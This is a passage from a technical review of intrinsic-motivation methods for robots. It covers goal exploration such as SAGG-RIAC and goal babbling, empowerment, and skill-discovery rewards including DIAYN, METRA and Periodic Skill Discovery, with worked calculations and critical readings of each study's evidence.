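2. **Try a movement.** The program finds remembered outcomes close to the goal and estimates a movement from the commands that produced them. If that brings the robot no closer than before, it takes the command with the nearest outcome and adds random changes. In the version for a walking robot, these changes are larger when the nearest outcome is further from the goal.
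3. **Record what happened.** The program stores every outcome with its command, including those of failed attempts.
4. **Score the attempt.** The program calculates the robot's competence and adds it to the region's record.
5. **Update the regions.** When a region has collected a set number of goals, 50 in one arm experiment, the program splits it in two. It looks for a split that gives the halves very different levels of interest without leaving either half nearly empty.

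Competence compares the distance still left with the distance at the start:

$$\Gamma = -\frac{D(\text{goal},\ \text{reached})}{D(\text{start},\ \text{goal})}$$

If the goal is 40 cm away and the hand stops 10 cm short, competence is −0.25. Perfect success scores 0, and in the arm experiments the score cannot fall below −1. The interest of a region then depends on its last $\zeta$ attempts:

$$\text{interest} = \frac{1}{\zeta}\left|\ \sum_{\text{older half}} \Gamma \;-\; \sum_{\text{newer half}} \Gamma\ \right|$$

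Suppose $\zeta$ is 20, and average competence rises from −0.8 in the older ten attempts to −0.5 in the newer ten. The interest is then $|-8+5|/20$, or 0.15. Like learning progress on predictions, this measure is near zero both for regions the robot has mastered and for regions it can never reach.

Because the formula takes the absolute value, a fall in competence counts as much as a rise. If a joint breaks, the robot returns to goals it had mastered and practises them again. The disadvantage is that random variation never averages out to zero. If single attempts vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the robot learns nothing, the region still has an average interest of about 0.036, roughly a quarter of the value for the real progress above.

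### What SAGG-RIAC achieved on three bodies

Baranes and Oudeyer tested the method on three simulated robots. In most of the experiments, the robot could not reach most of the goal space and had to discover this for itself.

| Robot | Command | Outcome | Size of goal space relative to reachable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with 7, 15 or 30 joints | One speed per joint | Hand position (2 numbers) | About 1 to 900 times |
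| Four-legged walker with 12 joints | 24 numbers | Position and heading (3 numbers) | More than 25 times |
| Arm with 4 joints and a fishing rod | 4 numbers | Where the float lands (2 numbers) | About 11 times |

The arm experiments compared four ways of exploring: goals chosen by interest, random goals, random movements, and curiosity about predictions applied directly to commands. After training, each arm tried to reach 100 test points. When a 15-joint arm could reach almost every available goal, both goal-based methods clearly beat the other two, and goals chosen by interest worked best. Curiosity about predictions did worse than random movement because it had to compare learning progress between regions of a 30-dimensional space (15 angles and 15 changes of angle), and no robot can collect enough data to do that well.

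In another set of tests, the advantage of goals over random movements depended on the number of joints. The goal space was more than nine times as large as the reachable area, and each arm made 200,000 small movements. With seven joints, random goals did no better than random movements, because the arm spent much of its time trying to reach points beyond its range. With 15 and 30 joints, random goals did better despite this wasted time. Choosing goals by interest gave the lowest errors on all the arms.

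The method performed worse when the goal space was much larger than the area the arm could reach. When the space was 100 times the reachable area, the method overtook random movement on the 15-joint arm only after 10,000 small movements, compared with 5,000 in smaller spaces. At 400 and 900 times, it did worse than random movement. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person still has to set at least approximate limits on the goals.

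Each of the walker's joints moved in a smooth wave, with 12 numbers setting the sizes of the waves and 12 setting their timing. After 10,000 trials of random commands, the walker had reached positions up to 5 units forwards or backwards and 2.5 units sideways. With SAGG-RIAC, it covered almost twice the range forwards and backwards and reached up to 7.5 units sideways. Random goals extended the range only slightly, so most of the gain came from how SAGG-RIAC chose its goals.

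The fishing arm swung its rod for two seconds and stopped, and the line carried the float onto the water. Random commands left a large part of the reachable water untouched, while SAGG-RIAC covered nearly all of it and aimed significantly better after 1,000 casts that hit the water. The difficulty came from the flexible line, which makes some places much harder to hit by chance than others, rather than from the size of the command space, since the robot had only four numbers to choose. Practising self-chosen goals therefore helps with this unevenness as well as with large command spaces.

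Baranes and Oudeyer also ran the method on a physical arm with eight joints and cheap motors, whose movements were off by 20% on average. A camera above the arm defined the goal space, which was over three times the size of the reachable area. The arm found the limits of its reach after 57 goals and then practised mostly within them. Baranes and Oudeyer did not compare the method with random movement, so the test shows only that it can work with imprecise motors.

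### Goal babbling and the danger of averaging

After about 6,000 casts, the fishing arm's errors rose for a while. It had found new ways to reach places it could already reach, and its estimates mixed the old and new solutions, which can fail because the average of two good solutions may be a bad one. For example, a straight arm one metre long can hold its hand half a metre above its base by pointing 30 degrees above the horizontal, or by pointing to the other side at 150 degrees. The average of those angles is 90 degrees, which puts the hand one metre up.

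*Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics* (Rolf, Steil and Gienger, 2010) defines goal babbling as learning a skill from scratch by repeatedly trying to accomplish many goals related to it. The robot learns an inverse model, which takes the desired hand position and returns joint angles, and uses this model to reach for goals from the first attempt.

The robot tries to move its hand in a straight line from one goal to the next and records examples along the way. If its model contains two conflicting solutions for one hand position, somewhere between them the hand must turn back or stay still while the joints move. The program can observe both. It gives each example a weight that falls from 1 to 0 as the hand's direction departs from the intended one, and multiplies that weight by the ratio of hand movement to joint movement. Examples from one of the conflicting solutions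 then count for more, and the model settles on that solution.

SAGG-RIAC stores how small changes in the joints move the hand and works backwards from these records when it needs a command. Rolf and Steil argue in *Goal Babbling* that learning directly which command reaches a goal is closer to what infants do, because an infant's first successful reaches seem to use one learned solution, without correction on the way. They report that arms with 50 joints needed only marginally more movements than arms with 2 to bring the error down to 10%. They also used the method on the Bionic Handling Assistant, a robot shaped like an elephant's trunk, despite strong sensor noise and delays.

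These results do not show that goal babbling is better than SAGG-RIAC, because the goals were easier. Baranes and Oudeyer point out that the earlier goal-babbling robots practised on a preset grid of points, which gave them the limits of their reach. Rayyes and Steil investigated a way around this in *Goal Babbling with Direction Sampling for simultaneous exploration and learning*, where a humanoid robot generates its goals along randomly chosen directions. Goal babbling and SAGG-RIAC also solve different parts of the problem, so a robot could choose goals by interest and then learn to reach them by goal babbling.

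### Learning the goal space from images

In all these experiments, engineers decided that only the position of a hand, a body or a float mattered, which reduced a large problem to two or three dimensions. A robot with only a camera has to find such a description itself, because a random set of pixel values is visual noise that it could never achieve as a goal.

Péré and colleagues split the problem into two stages. First, the robot passively watches an object in many positions, and a network learns to compress each image into a few numbers. The program also estimates which combinations of those numbers are common. In the second stage, the robot picks its goals from the common combinations, so most of them correspond to possible scenes. It then tries to reach each goal, starting from the remembered movement whose result was closest to it.

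The team tested this with a simulated arm that could move and rotate an object. They measured how evenly the outcomes covered everything physically possible. With a variational autoencoder, a common type of compression network, the arm explored about as well as it did with features designed by engineers. Allowing more numbers than were needed to describe the scene did no harm, but a more elaborate version of the autoencoder made exploration less efficient. The robot chose its goals at random, so these results concern the goal space and not the measure of interest.

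Schillaci, Pico Villalpando and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Episodic Memories for Robot Exploration of High-Dimensional Sensory Spaces*, combined compressed images with a measure of progress. Their simulated farm robot moved a camera over plants, and its goals were images from a preset list. For each goal, the program tracked how much the error in predicting the compressed image changed from one attempt to the next. It also stored old experiences and retrained its networks on them, because the networks otherwise forgot places the camera had not visited recently. The study shows that goals can be images, but the robot had only two motors, so it does not show that this works for a complicated body.

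The compression network retains whatever varied while the robot was watching, and the robot may be unable to affect some of it. Suppose the network describes a scene with four numbers between 0 and 1, two for the position of a block and two for a ball that rolls about at random. Each goal now specifies a place for both. This causes two problems:

- **The robot starts from the wrong movement.** Among 1,000 remembered outcomes spread evenly over the block's possible positions, the closest in terms of the block alone is typically about 0.016 away from the goal. If the program has to match the ball as well, the movement it picks leaves the block about 0.08 away, five times as far.
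- **Success looks like failure.** Even if the robot puts the block in exactly the right place, the ball is an average of 0.52 away from its goal. Competence on the whole scene stays low, and its changes are mostly noise.

Giving each object its own goal space, often called a module, avoids both problems. The robot first chooses an object and then a goal for it, and ignores the other objects when it searches its memory and scores the attempt. The joystick robot built by Forestier and colleagues used modules and chose between objects according to its recent progress with each, so it mostly neglected the many objects it could not move.

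However, its engineers had supplied the list of objects. A learned description is not already divided into objects, and one number in it may depend on both the block and the ball. What the robot sees in the passive stage does not show where to divide the description, because the robot has not yet acted and cannot know which changes it will be able to cause.

### Too many goals to measure progress

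Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011) explain in *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration* that choosing goals by progress has two limits that better goal spaces do not remove. Measuring progress requires many attempts close together, which becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. The set of possible goals may also be unbounded, and then no robot could sample every part of it in a lifetime, whatever measure of interest it used.

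A rough calculation shows how soon the first limit applies. Suppose the program divides each dimension of the goal space into ten and needs 20 attempts in each region to measure progress. Two dimensions take 2,000 attempts, or four hours at the joystick robot's 7.2 seconds each. Three take 40 hours, and six take over four and a half years. SAGG-RIAC needs fewer attempts because it splits the space only where it has practised, but the number still grows with each added dimension. Goal exploration therefore makes a large command space manageable only when the outcome space is small.

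Nguyen and colleagues added a teacher who gave demonstrations to SAGG-RIAC. Their simulated arm had six joints and held a fishing rod, and each movement took 24 numbers to specify. After every 150 movements, the teacher showed the robot how to reach one of 27 points, chosen at random from those the robot had not yet reached. The robot copied the movement several times with small variations, then went back to choosing its own goals.

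In 5,000 movements, enough for about 33 demonstrations, this robot aimed more accurately than one that only explored and one that only copied. It also practised in a region of the water that the robot without a teacher had ignored completely. Very few commands send the hook there, so without a teacher the robot was unlikely to make the progress that could have led it to practise there.

The teacher, however, was an unusually good program. It used the same 24 numbers as the robot, so the robot could copy its movements exactly. It also had access to about 70,000 outcomes from earlier runs of random exploration and SAGG-RIAC, and had selected the most repeatable movement for each of its 27 points. So part of the benefit came from far more experience than the robot had. A robot can learn from demonstrations where to start practising, but it still needs many attempts there to measure progress,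 and someone has to know which points are worth showing.

A movement primitive is a preset movement pattern with a few adjustable settings, such as the waves in the walker's joints. Primitives shorten the search for a command, and Baranes and Oudeyer used them for both the walker and the fishing arm. They warn that there can still be several dozen settings. Primitives reduce a large goal space only by making some outcomes impossible. For example, a robot whose joints can only follow waves of a fixed frequency will never learn to take a single careful step.

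**Staged release of joints.** Infants do not gain control of their whole body at once, and a robot could start with a few joints and unlock others as it becomes competent. With ten settings per joint, three free joints have 1,000 postures, while 15 have $10^{15}$. The hand can also reach fewer places at first, which temporarily limits the robot's goals. Of the three remedies, only this one is aimed directly at the second limit. Baranes and Oudeyer propose it for that reason, but their 2013 experiments did not include it. It would postpone the full problem without making it smaller, so whether it helps depends on how much of what the robot learns with three joints remains useful with 15.

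Newer programs try to predict progress instead of measuring it for every goal. Desvaux and colleagues describe IMAGINE, a program from 2020 whose goals are phrases. It learns from a partner's descriptions, such as "grasp any blue thing", and recombines the words into goals nobody has given it, such as "grasp red cat". MAGELLAN, from 2025, uses a large language model to help predict how much progress each goal would bring. If similar phrases offer similar progress, practising one goal helps predict progress on many others, so the program needs fewer attempts per goal. However, the robot must still find the movements that achieve the goal, and a goal space made of language is even less bounded than one made of positions.

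### Do animals explore this way?

Infants inspired goal babbling. Rolf and colleagues cite findings that babies make goal-directed arm movements within days of birth, long before they can grasp anything. Desvaux and colleagues review experiments in which people choose freely between tasks. In a 2021 experiment, people used information about their own competence to avoid easy tasks, and the models that best predicted their choices included learning progress. This is evidence for the principle behind SAGG-RIAC, though the participants chose from a short list and did not have to invent their own goals.

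In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of intrinsic rewards with an animal, the fruit fly. They trained a simulated fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards and no task. The fly had vision, smell and proprioception, and every tenth of a second it chose one of seven ready-made behaviours: walking forwards, turning left or right (gently or hard), stopping, or grooming. They did one training run per reward, each lasting 50 million choices.

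The team then fixed each trained fly in place on top of a simulated ball, in darkness and without smells, for nine sessions of 30 minutes. This setup copied an experiment in which biologists had recorded the brains of nine real flies. In the real flies, activity in a region called the inferior posterior slope helped predict the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds before it happened. Kutscher and colleagues tested whether activity in each simulated fly's network did the same. They also tried to predict turns from the fly's earlier movement alone.

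The table gives the results for the real flies and six of the rewards. Accuracy is the average of the scores on left and right turns, so guessing earns 50%. Turning bias is the logarithm of the ratio of right turns to left turns, and its standard deviation measures how much individual flies or sessions differ.

| Fly | Accuracy from brain or network | Accuracy from movement | Spread of turning bias |
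|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.90 |
| DIAYN (distinct behaviour for each code) | 82.1% | 74.7% | 2.27 |
| NGU (novelty) | 65.4% | 66.3% | 1.46 (6 of 9 sessions) |
| γ-progress (falling prediction error) | 60.3% | 72.4% | 0.96 |
| CSF (distinct behaviour for each code) | 52.7% | 59.0% | 1.03 |
| APT (variety of situations) | 51.6% | 53.4% | 0.27 |
| MAX (disagreement between world models) | 50.0% | 92.2% | undefined in 8 of 9 sessions |

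Five other rewards also scored 50% from the network. The remaining nine produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction, so they had no score. Kutscher and colleagues conclude that DIAYN best accounts for the real flies, because it came closest to the real flies' ratio of the two accuracies and to their individual differences.

None of the 20 rewards has the agent choose a goal and measure its progress towards it, so the study cannot show whether goal exploration predicts animal behaviour better than the alternatives. DIAYN gives the agent a code at the start of each episode and rewards it for behaviour that reveals the code, but the agent does not choose the code and no outcome counts as reaching it. DIAYN's result also does not favour competence-based rewards in general, since most of the others in the study did badly.

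Even the case for DIAYN is weaker than the table suggests. The team pooled turns from all nine flies, and some flies turned mostly one way. For example, one made 140 left turns and 2 right, while another made 27 left and 543 right. By the study's counts, always guessing each fly's more common direction would be 61% accurate. The simulated flies with DIAYN kept one code for a whole session and differed at least as much, so their networks may have predicted turns largely by representing the code. Raw readings of their joints and bodies predicted turns with 79% accuracy, only three points less than the network.

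The biologists who recorded the flies attribute some of the variation that DIAYN matched to small differences in how each fly was mounted on the ball, so that part may not come from the flies themselves. The match in turning also doesn't include how often the flies turned. Real flies turned about 14 times a minute, while those trained with DIAYN turned about 6 times.

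## Rewards for control and for distinct skills

Goal exploration requires a space of outcomes from which the robot can choose. A robot can also receive a reward for its influence over what it will sense, whichever outcome it later pursues. Empowerment is the most direct measure of this influence, but it requires a great deal of computation. DIAYN, one of the rewards in the fly study, is related to empowerment and requires less computation.

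### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. They treated a robot's body and surroundings as a communication channel, with actions as the messages sent and later sensations as the messages received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information, in bits, that a sensation can carry on average about the action before it. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, define it for a situation $s$ as

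$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,\,s'} p(a)\, p(s' \mid a, s)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a, s)}{p(s' \mid s)}.$$

Here $p(s' \mid a, s)$ is the probability of sensing $s'$ after action $a$, and $p(s' \mid s)$ is its average over all actions. The mutual information $I$ is the amount by which knowing the sensation reduces uncertainty about the action. The maximum is over $p(a)$, how often the robot takes each action.

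Suppose a wheeled robot can move one step north, south, east or west. On an open floor, each move leads to a different place, so the robot's new position identifies the move, and its empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. In the north-east corner of a room, the moves north and east both leave the robot where it is. Only three outcomes remain, and the empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. Choosing the four moves equally often would convey only 1.5 bits, because half the moves would have the same result. The maximum is reached when each outcome has a probability of one third, which the two blocked moves share between them.

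Empowerment also depends on how reliably the robot's actions work. If the wheels slip on the open floor, so that one move in ten ends in one of the other three places at random, empowerment is 1.37 bits, less than in the corner without slipping. If all four actions changed a television to a random channel, empowerment would be zero. A reward for empowerment therefore resists the noisy-TV problem, at least once the robot has accurate estimates of the probabilities. The reward also doesn't fade with practice, so a robot that has found the situation with the highest empowerment has no incentive to leave.

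The calculation is easy with four actions and certain outcomes. It becomes much harder with many actuators, for three reasons:

- **Commands.** The formula needs the probabilities of the outcomes for every possible command, and the simulated arm with 50 muscles has about $10^{15}$ of them.
- **Time.** A muscle hardly moves anything in one time step, so a useful measure has to consider sequences of commands. Even the wheeled robot has over a million different sequences of ten moves.
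- **The maximum.** The program has to search for the best frequencies of the actions, and then repeat the search for every situation.

If a robot's hand can end up in only 100 distinguishable places, its empowerment is at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, however many muscles drive it. But a program computing this must identify the redundant commands before it can skip them.

### Children, adults and agents in one game

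Lidayan and colleagues did not train any agent on empowerment because computing it was too demanding. They calculated it afterwards from records of people and agents playing Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. The human players were 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, who could play for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score.

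The team trained 13 agents with each of three rewards: APT, given for encountering a variety of situations; NovelD, given for reaching the edge of familiar territory; and an extrinsic reward, given mainly for achievements such as making a pickaxe. Each agent took a million steps, while the children averaged about 1,300 actions and the adults 2,700.

Adults made more progress than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures. The NovelD agents did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to perform similarly. However, the people began with a lifetime of knowledge, and most had played Minecraft.

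Adults with more achievements also had higher entropy (a measure of the variety of their situations), information gain and empowerment. Among children, overall achievement rose with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a child can gain a lot of information by trying many actions that have no effect.

These correlations are weak evidence that people seek empowerment. The measure sums the empowerment of every situation in a player's record, and a situation includes the tools and materials the player carries. A player who makes more tools therefore passes through more situations, which can raise the total even if the player isn't seeking control.

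Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding variety early in exploration and control later, but they did not test this on an agent. Their APT agents were rewarded for variety but ended with less of it than the other trained agents. The reward depended on everything the agents observed, but the team measured variety only in what a player was facing, carrying or gaining, so the agents may have pursued differences that did not matter in the game.

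Another result fits the case for self-chosen goals. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often earned more achievements per game (correlation 0.80). With so few children, it is unclear whether stating goals helped or whether keener players stated more of them.

### From actions to skills

Empowerment is easier to handle if the robot chooses between a few long behaviours instead of a vast number of commands. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, a method in which each behaviour is a skill with its own code, $z$. The program draws the code at random for each episode. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the method can be interpreted as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills.

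The reward comes from the mutual information between the code and the situations the robot visits:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S).$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the code before anyone observes the robot, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Written as an average over codes and situations, this is

$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big].$$

The program can't calculate $p(z \mid s)$, the true probability of a code given a situation, because that would require knowing everything that every skill does. It therefore trains a second network, the discriminator $q$, to infer the code from the situation. Replacing $p(z \mid s)$ with $q(z \mid s)$ can only lower the average, because the difference between the two averages is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Increasing the new average therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for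 the mutual information, and the expression inside it becomes the reward:

$$r_t = \log q(z \mid s_t) - \log p(z).$$

With four equally likely codes, $p(z)$ is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the correct code a probability of 0.25, which is chance level, the reward is 0. At 0.9 the reward is 1.85 bits, and at 1 it reaches its maximum of 2 bits. The policy and the discriminator improve together, because more distinctive behaviour makes the code easier to infer.

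Eysenbach and colleagues give the discriminator the situation but not the commands, because a command that changes nothing is no use as a skill. They also keep all codes equally likely throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned how often to use each code and soon trained only a handful of skills.

### Why a change of posture is enough

The reward depends on whether the discriminator can tell the skills apart, not on how different they are. Suppose a robot with four codes holds its elbow at 40, 41, 42 or 43 degrees, depending on the code, and its sensor is accurate to a tenth of a degree. The discriminator soon identifies every code, and the robot earns 2 bits per step without going anywhere. Walking to four different rooms would earn it at most 2 bits per step, and possibly less while the routes overlapped.

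A robot with more joints can hold more distinct postures. Twelve joints with only two distinguishable settings each allow 4,096 postures, so the robot could acquire thousands of distinct skills without taking a step.

Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference is enough to distinguish two skills, so they added a reward for varied commands, as Tinker and colleagues later did. If random commands make the elbow tremble by 5 degrees, the discriminator can't separate postures 1 degree apart, so the skills have to differ more. This produced running and hopping on several simulated bodies. However, the skills still need to differ only enough for the discriminator to separate them despite the trembling.

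In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, using 100 codes. When a single discriminator received the robot's speed, rotation, tilt, joint angles and joint speeds, the reward rose faster than in any other version they tested, but most skills consisted of standing still in different poses.

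A designer can prevent this by hiding the joints from the discriminator. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator for a simulated four-legged "ant" only the position of its centre of mass. The resulting skills helped more with a navigation task than those learned from all 111 sensor readings. But the designer has to know in advance which readings matter.

### Paying for distance

In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence in mutual information with a Wasserstein distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does not depend on how far apart two situations are, whereas the Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They defined the distance between two situations as the smallest number of time steps the robot needs to get from one to the other.

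After some simplification, this leads to a reward with a geometrical meaning. An encoder network, $\phi$, places every situation at a point on a learned map, and the skill code $z$ is an arrow that names a direction on it. The robot earns

$$r_t = \big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big)^{\top} z, \qquad \text{with } \lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \le 1$$

for any two situations $s$ and $s'$ that are one time step apart. If the code is the arrow (1, 0), a step of (1, 0) on the map earns 1, and a step of (0.6, 0.8), which goes partly sideways, earns 0.6. Standing still earns nothing, and moving backwards costs as much as moving forwards earns.

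When the program adds up these rewards over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel, so the total depends only on how far the robot ends up from its starting point on the map, in the direction of the code. Suppose an elbow can turn by 1 degree in one time step. Two postures 1 degree apart are then at most one unit apart on the map, so holding a slightly different posture earns at most 1 in the whole episode. Walking steadily for 200 time steps can earn up to 200. Without the limit on step length, the encoder could increase the reward indefinitely by enlarging the map.

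Training stretches the map as far as the limit allows, so a map with only two dimensions tends to represent whatever takes the most steps to change. For a robot on an open floor, that is its position, because a joint can swing through its whole range in a few steps. The reward also suits cameras, since the number of steps between two places doesn't depend on how many pixels differ.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA discovered varied ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid when their only input was images of 64 by 64 pixels. An earlier method that maximised distances between raw observations worked on simpler bodies with joint readings but failed with images. ICM and RND, the two prediction-based rewards described earlier, failed to explore the whole floor even on an ant with 29 readings, which Park and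 colleagues attribute to the endless supply of new joint positions.

The comparison suited METRA in some respects. The team measured the walking robots' coverage by position on the floor, which METRA's map tends to represent, and coloured the floor so that the images showed where the robot was. In a kitchen scene, where objects mattered more than distance, the exploration methods also did reasonably well.

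The map has its own weakness because distance on it is the same in both directions. A robot can fall over in a few steps but may need many more to get up. The distance between standing and lying can't exceed the smaller number of steps, so the two are close together on the map and the robot earns little reward for getting up.

### Rhythm as a skill

METRA gives the largest rewards for covering distance quickly, so it doesn't encourage a robot to learn a slow walk as well as a fast one. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025), from a different team, instead rewards movements that repeat at a chosen rhythm. The code is a whole number $L$, and the robot should return to the same situation every $2L$ steps.

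The encoder in Periodic Skill Discovery (PSD) arranges situations around a circle of diameter $L$. Training pushes situations that are $L$ steps apart to opposite sides, and limits the distance between consecutive ones to $L \sin(\pi/2L)$, the side of a regular polygon with $2L$ corners. The reward depends on how close each step comes to that length:

$$r_t = \exp\!\Big(-\kappa \big(\lVert \phi_L(s_{t+1}) - \phi_L(s_t) \rVert - L \sin\tfrac{\pi}{2L}\big)^2\Big),$$

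where $\kappa$ sets how strictly the robot has to match it. The correct length is 1.564 for $L = 10$ and 1.569 for $L = 20$. The robot therefore moves around both circles at almost the same speed, and the larger one takes twice as long. The program widens the range of rhythms when the robot can follow the fastest or slowest one so far, and narrows it when the robot fails.

With $L = 20$, the simulated ant completed about five cycles in 200 steps, as intended. Park and colleagues also analysed the frequencies in 16 skills from each of five methods. PSD's skills covered a wide range of frequencies, while METRA's were concentrated in narrow bands and DIAYN's were often static or partly random.

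A robot can move rhythmically without going anywhere, for example by waving one leg. When the team tested the skills on hurdles and slippery ground, they had to add an extrinsic reward for forward speed, which they gave to every method. PSD had the highest average score on all four tests, but these scores are weak evidence of what it would achieve with intrinsic rewards alone. In a separate experiment, they added PSD's reward to METRA's. The robot could then vary its direction with one code and its rhythm with the other, without any extrinsic reward.

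### Splitting the observation and the code

Using separate codes also makes it easier to learn many combinations. Suppose a robot should be able to combine ten speeds, ten turning rates and ten tilts in any way. With a single code, the discriminator would have to distinguish 1,000 skills, whereas with separate codes for speed, turning rate and tilt, three discriminators would have to distinguish only ten values each.

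Cui and colleagues' method, MOD-Skill, splits only the observation. Three discriminators try to identify the same code, each from a different part of the observation. The first receives the robot's speed and rotation, the second its tilt, and the third its joint angles and joint speeds. The reward is the average of their three scores, so the robot earns the maximum only if each skill is distinctive in its motion, tilt and posture. If only the third discriminator can identify the code, the robot earns a third of the maximum.

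The team measured variety by dividing the range of each of nine readings (three each for speed, rotation and tilt) into 50 intervals and counting how many intervals the 100 skills reached.

| What the discriminators received | Intervals reached |
|---|---|
| One: speed and rotation | 42.9% |
| One: speed, rotation and tilt | 49.6% |
| One: all of these plus the joints | 22.2% |
| Three: each with its own part | 58.7% |

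MOD-Skill's gain over the best single discriminator is 9.1 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms. That discriminator received the same nine readings that the team measured, so the gain isn't due to a measure that favoured MOD-Skill. But the count treats each reading separately, so a set of skills could score well without combining speeds and tilts in many ways.

Cui and colleagues also changed the policy network to contain six smaller networks. A calculation removes any overlap between their outputs before the policy mixes them. The reward rose much faster than with an ordinary network or with six networks whose outputs could overlap. The trained policy also worked on a physical Unitree A1 robot, where the team demonstrated its skills but did not measure their variety.

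### Divide, Discover, Deploy

*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) splits both the observation and the code into parts. It builds on DUSDi, a 2024 method that uses DIAYN's reward for each part and penalizes the robot when the code for one part is easy to infer from the other parts of the observation. The penalty discourages the robot from, say, leaning to one side whenever it receives the code for a certain speed.

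Cathomen and colleagues' main change was to choose the reward for each part separately. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, can travel indefinitely across a floor, so METRA's reward for distance suits its position. Its tilt and turning speed are limited, so they used DIAYN's reward for those parts. They also altered METRA's reward as training progressed, so that a shorter arrow came to mean slower movement.

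Some parts conflict, since a robot can't walk away and stand still at once. The program therefore draws a random weight for each part and gives the weights to the policy along with the codes. Each reward also has its own value function. The program compares what happened with each function's prediction and combines the differences, called advantages:

$$A = \sum_i \lambda_i A_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of part $i$. Suppose an action turns out 0.5 better than predicted for position and 0.5 worse for turning. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the total is +0.1, and the action becomes more likely. With the weights exchanged, it is −0.1, and the action becomes less likely. This separates the effects of an action on different rewards, though not the contributions of different actuators.

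The other additions came from knowledge of the robot:

- **Mirror symmetry.** ANYmal-D is nearly the same from left to right and from front to back. The program turns each experience into four by reflecting the readings, the commands and the codes.
- **A style reward.** One extra part, with its own weight, pays the robot for standing level at a height of 55 cm, with little effort and without its body, thighs or shanks touching anything. The robot can fall back on this behaviour when the other weights are low.
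- **Fixed penalties.** The robot always loses reward for exceeding its limits on force, speed and joint angle, and loses a great deal for turning over.
- **Changing codes.** The program changes the codes during an episode. Without this, the robot tended to continue its first skill whatever code came next.

The team trained the policy in simulation, with 2,048 copies of the robot on increasingly rough ground. Training took less than a day on one graphics card. They compared five ways of rewarding position and turning. The table gives the spread of the average positions and turning rates across more than 10,000 codes. A second policy then learned from a task reward which codes to use, and the last column gives the share of trials in which the robot reached a target up to 15 metres away using that policy.

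| Reward | Spread of positions | Spread of turning rates | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, one code | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3% |
| METRA, one code | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30% |
| DIAYN for each part | 1.36 | 1.81 | 4% |
| METRA for each part | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 80% |

The mixture was the only method with a large spread in both columns, though it did not have the largest in either. Its success rate was close to the 87% of a similar system with a hand-tuned walking controller. A policy that learned the task by commanding the joints directly reached the target in only 0.4% of trials. Results for the better methods varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for the mixture, so the exact gap between its success rate and that of the hand-tuned system is uncertain.

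On the physical robot, an operator set the codes by hand. The robot walked while pitching its body and turned while crouching, without further training after the simulation. These demonstrations show that the skills can work on real hardware, but not how often they fail.

### How much the designers contributed

The designers chose position and turning as the quantities to vary, but did not specify how the robot should move its legs. The navigation task then set a target position and heading, so the designers had effectively specified which quantities would matter, though not which values the robot would need.

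The choice of rewards also had a large effect. With the same two parts, success was 4% when both used DIAYN, 9% when both used METRA, and 80% with the mixture. Every method in the table had the style reward and the penalties, so these cannot explain the differences. A team working with an unfamiliar robot body might not know which combination to choose.

The style reward and penalties have 15 terms, each weighted by hand. In a separate test, removing the style reward increased forbidden thigh contacts from 0.03% to 4% of time steps. Removing it also made the position and turning skills less consistent with their codes, so the style reward helped the robot learn distinct skills as well as move safely.

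The evidence for the other additions is weaker. With four DIAYN parts and the style reward, random weights raised the scores for every part. But the team counted each trial mainly towards the parts with high weights in that trial, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The weights made no significant difference in a harder test, where each part rewarded movement within a different quarter of the floor and the robot could satisfy only one at a time. Cathomen and colleagues suspect this was because the encoders still trained on data from trials in which their own part had little weight.

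Mirror symmetry made the skills more balanced, so the robot turned equally well in both directions, but it didn't speed up learning and often lowered the scores for METRA's parts. When the team added the position of each foot as a part, symmetry kept the robot from learning to lift a single foot. Without symmetry, it learned to lift one foot but not the other three.

Choosing the right part was not enough to learn a skill that depended on a rare event. The team put a 10 kg box in the simulation and made its position a separate part. The robot rarely walked to the box, so the new reward hardly ever changed. Adding RND did not help, because its bonus had faded by the time the robot might have discovered what the box could do. A bonus for disagreement between several value functions stayed high, but the robot learned nothing useful from it. In a simpler version, the box moved easily and a second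 policy chose among skills the robot had already learned. The robot then pushed the box, but only by running into it.

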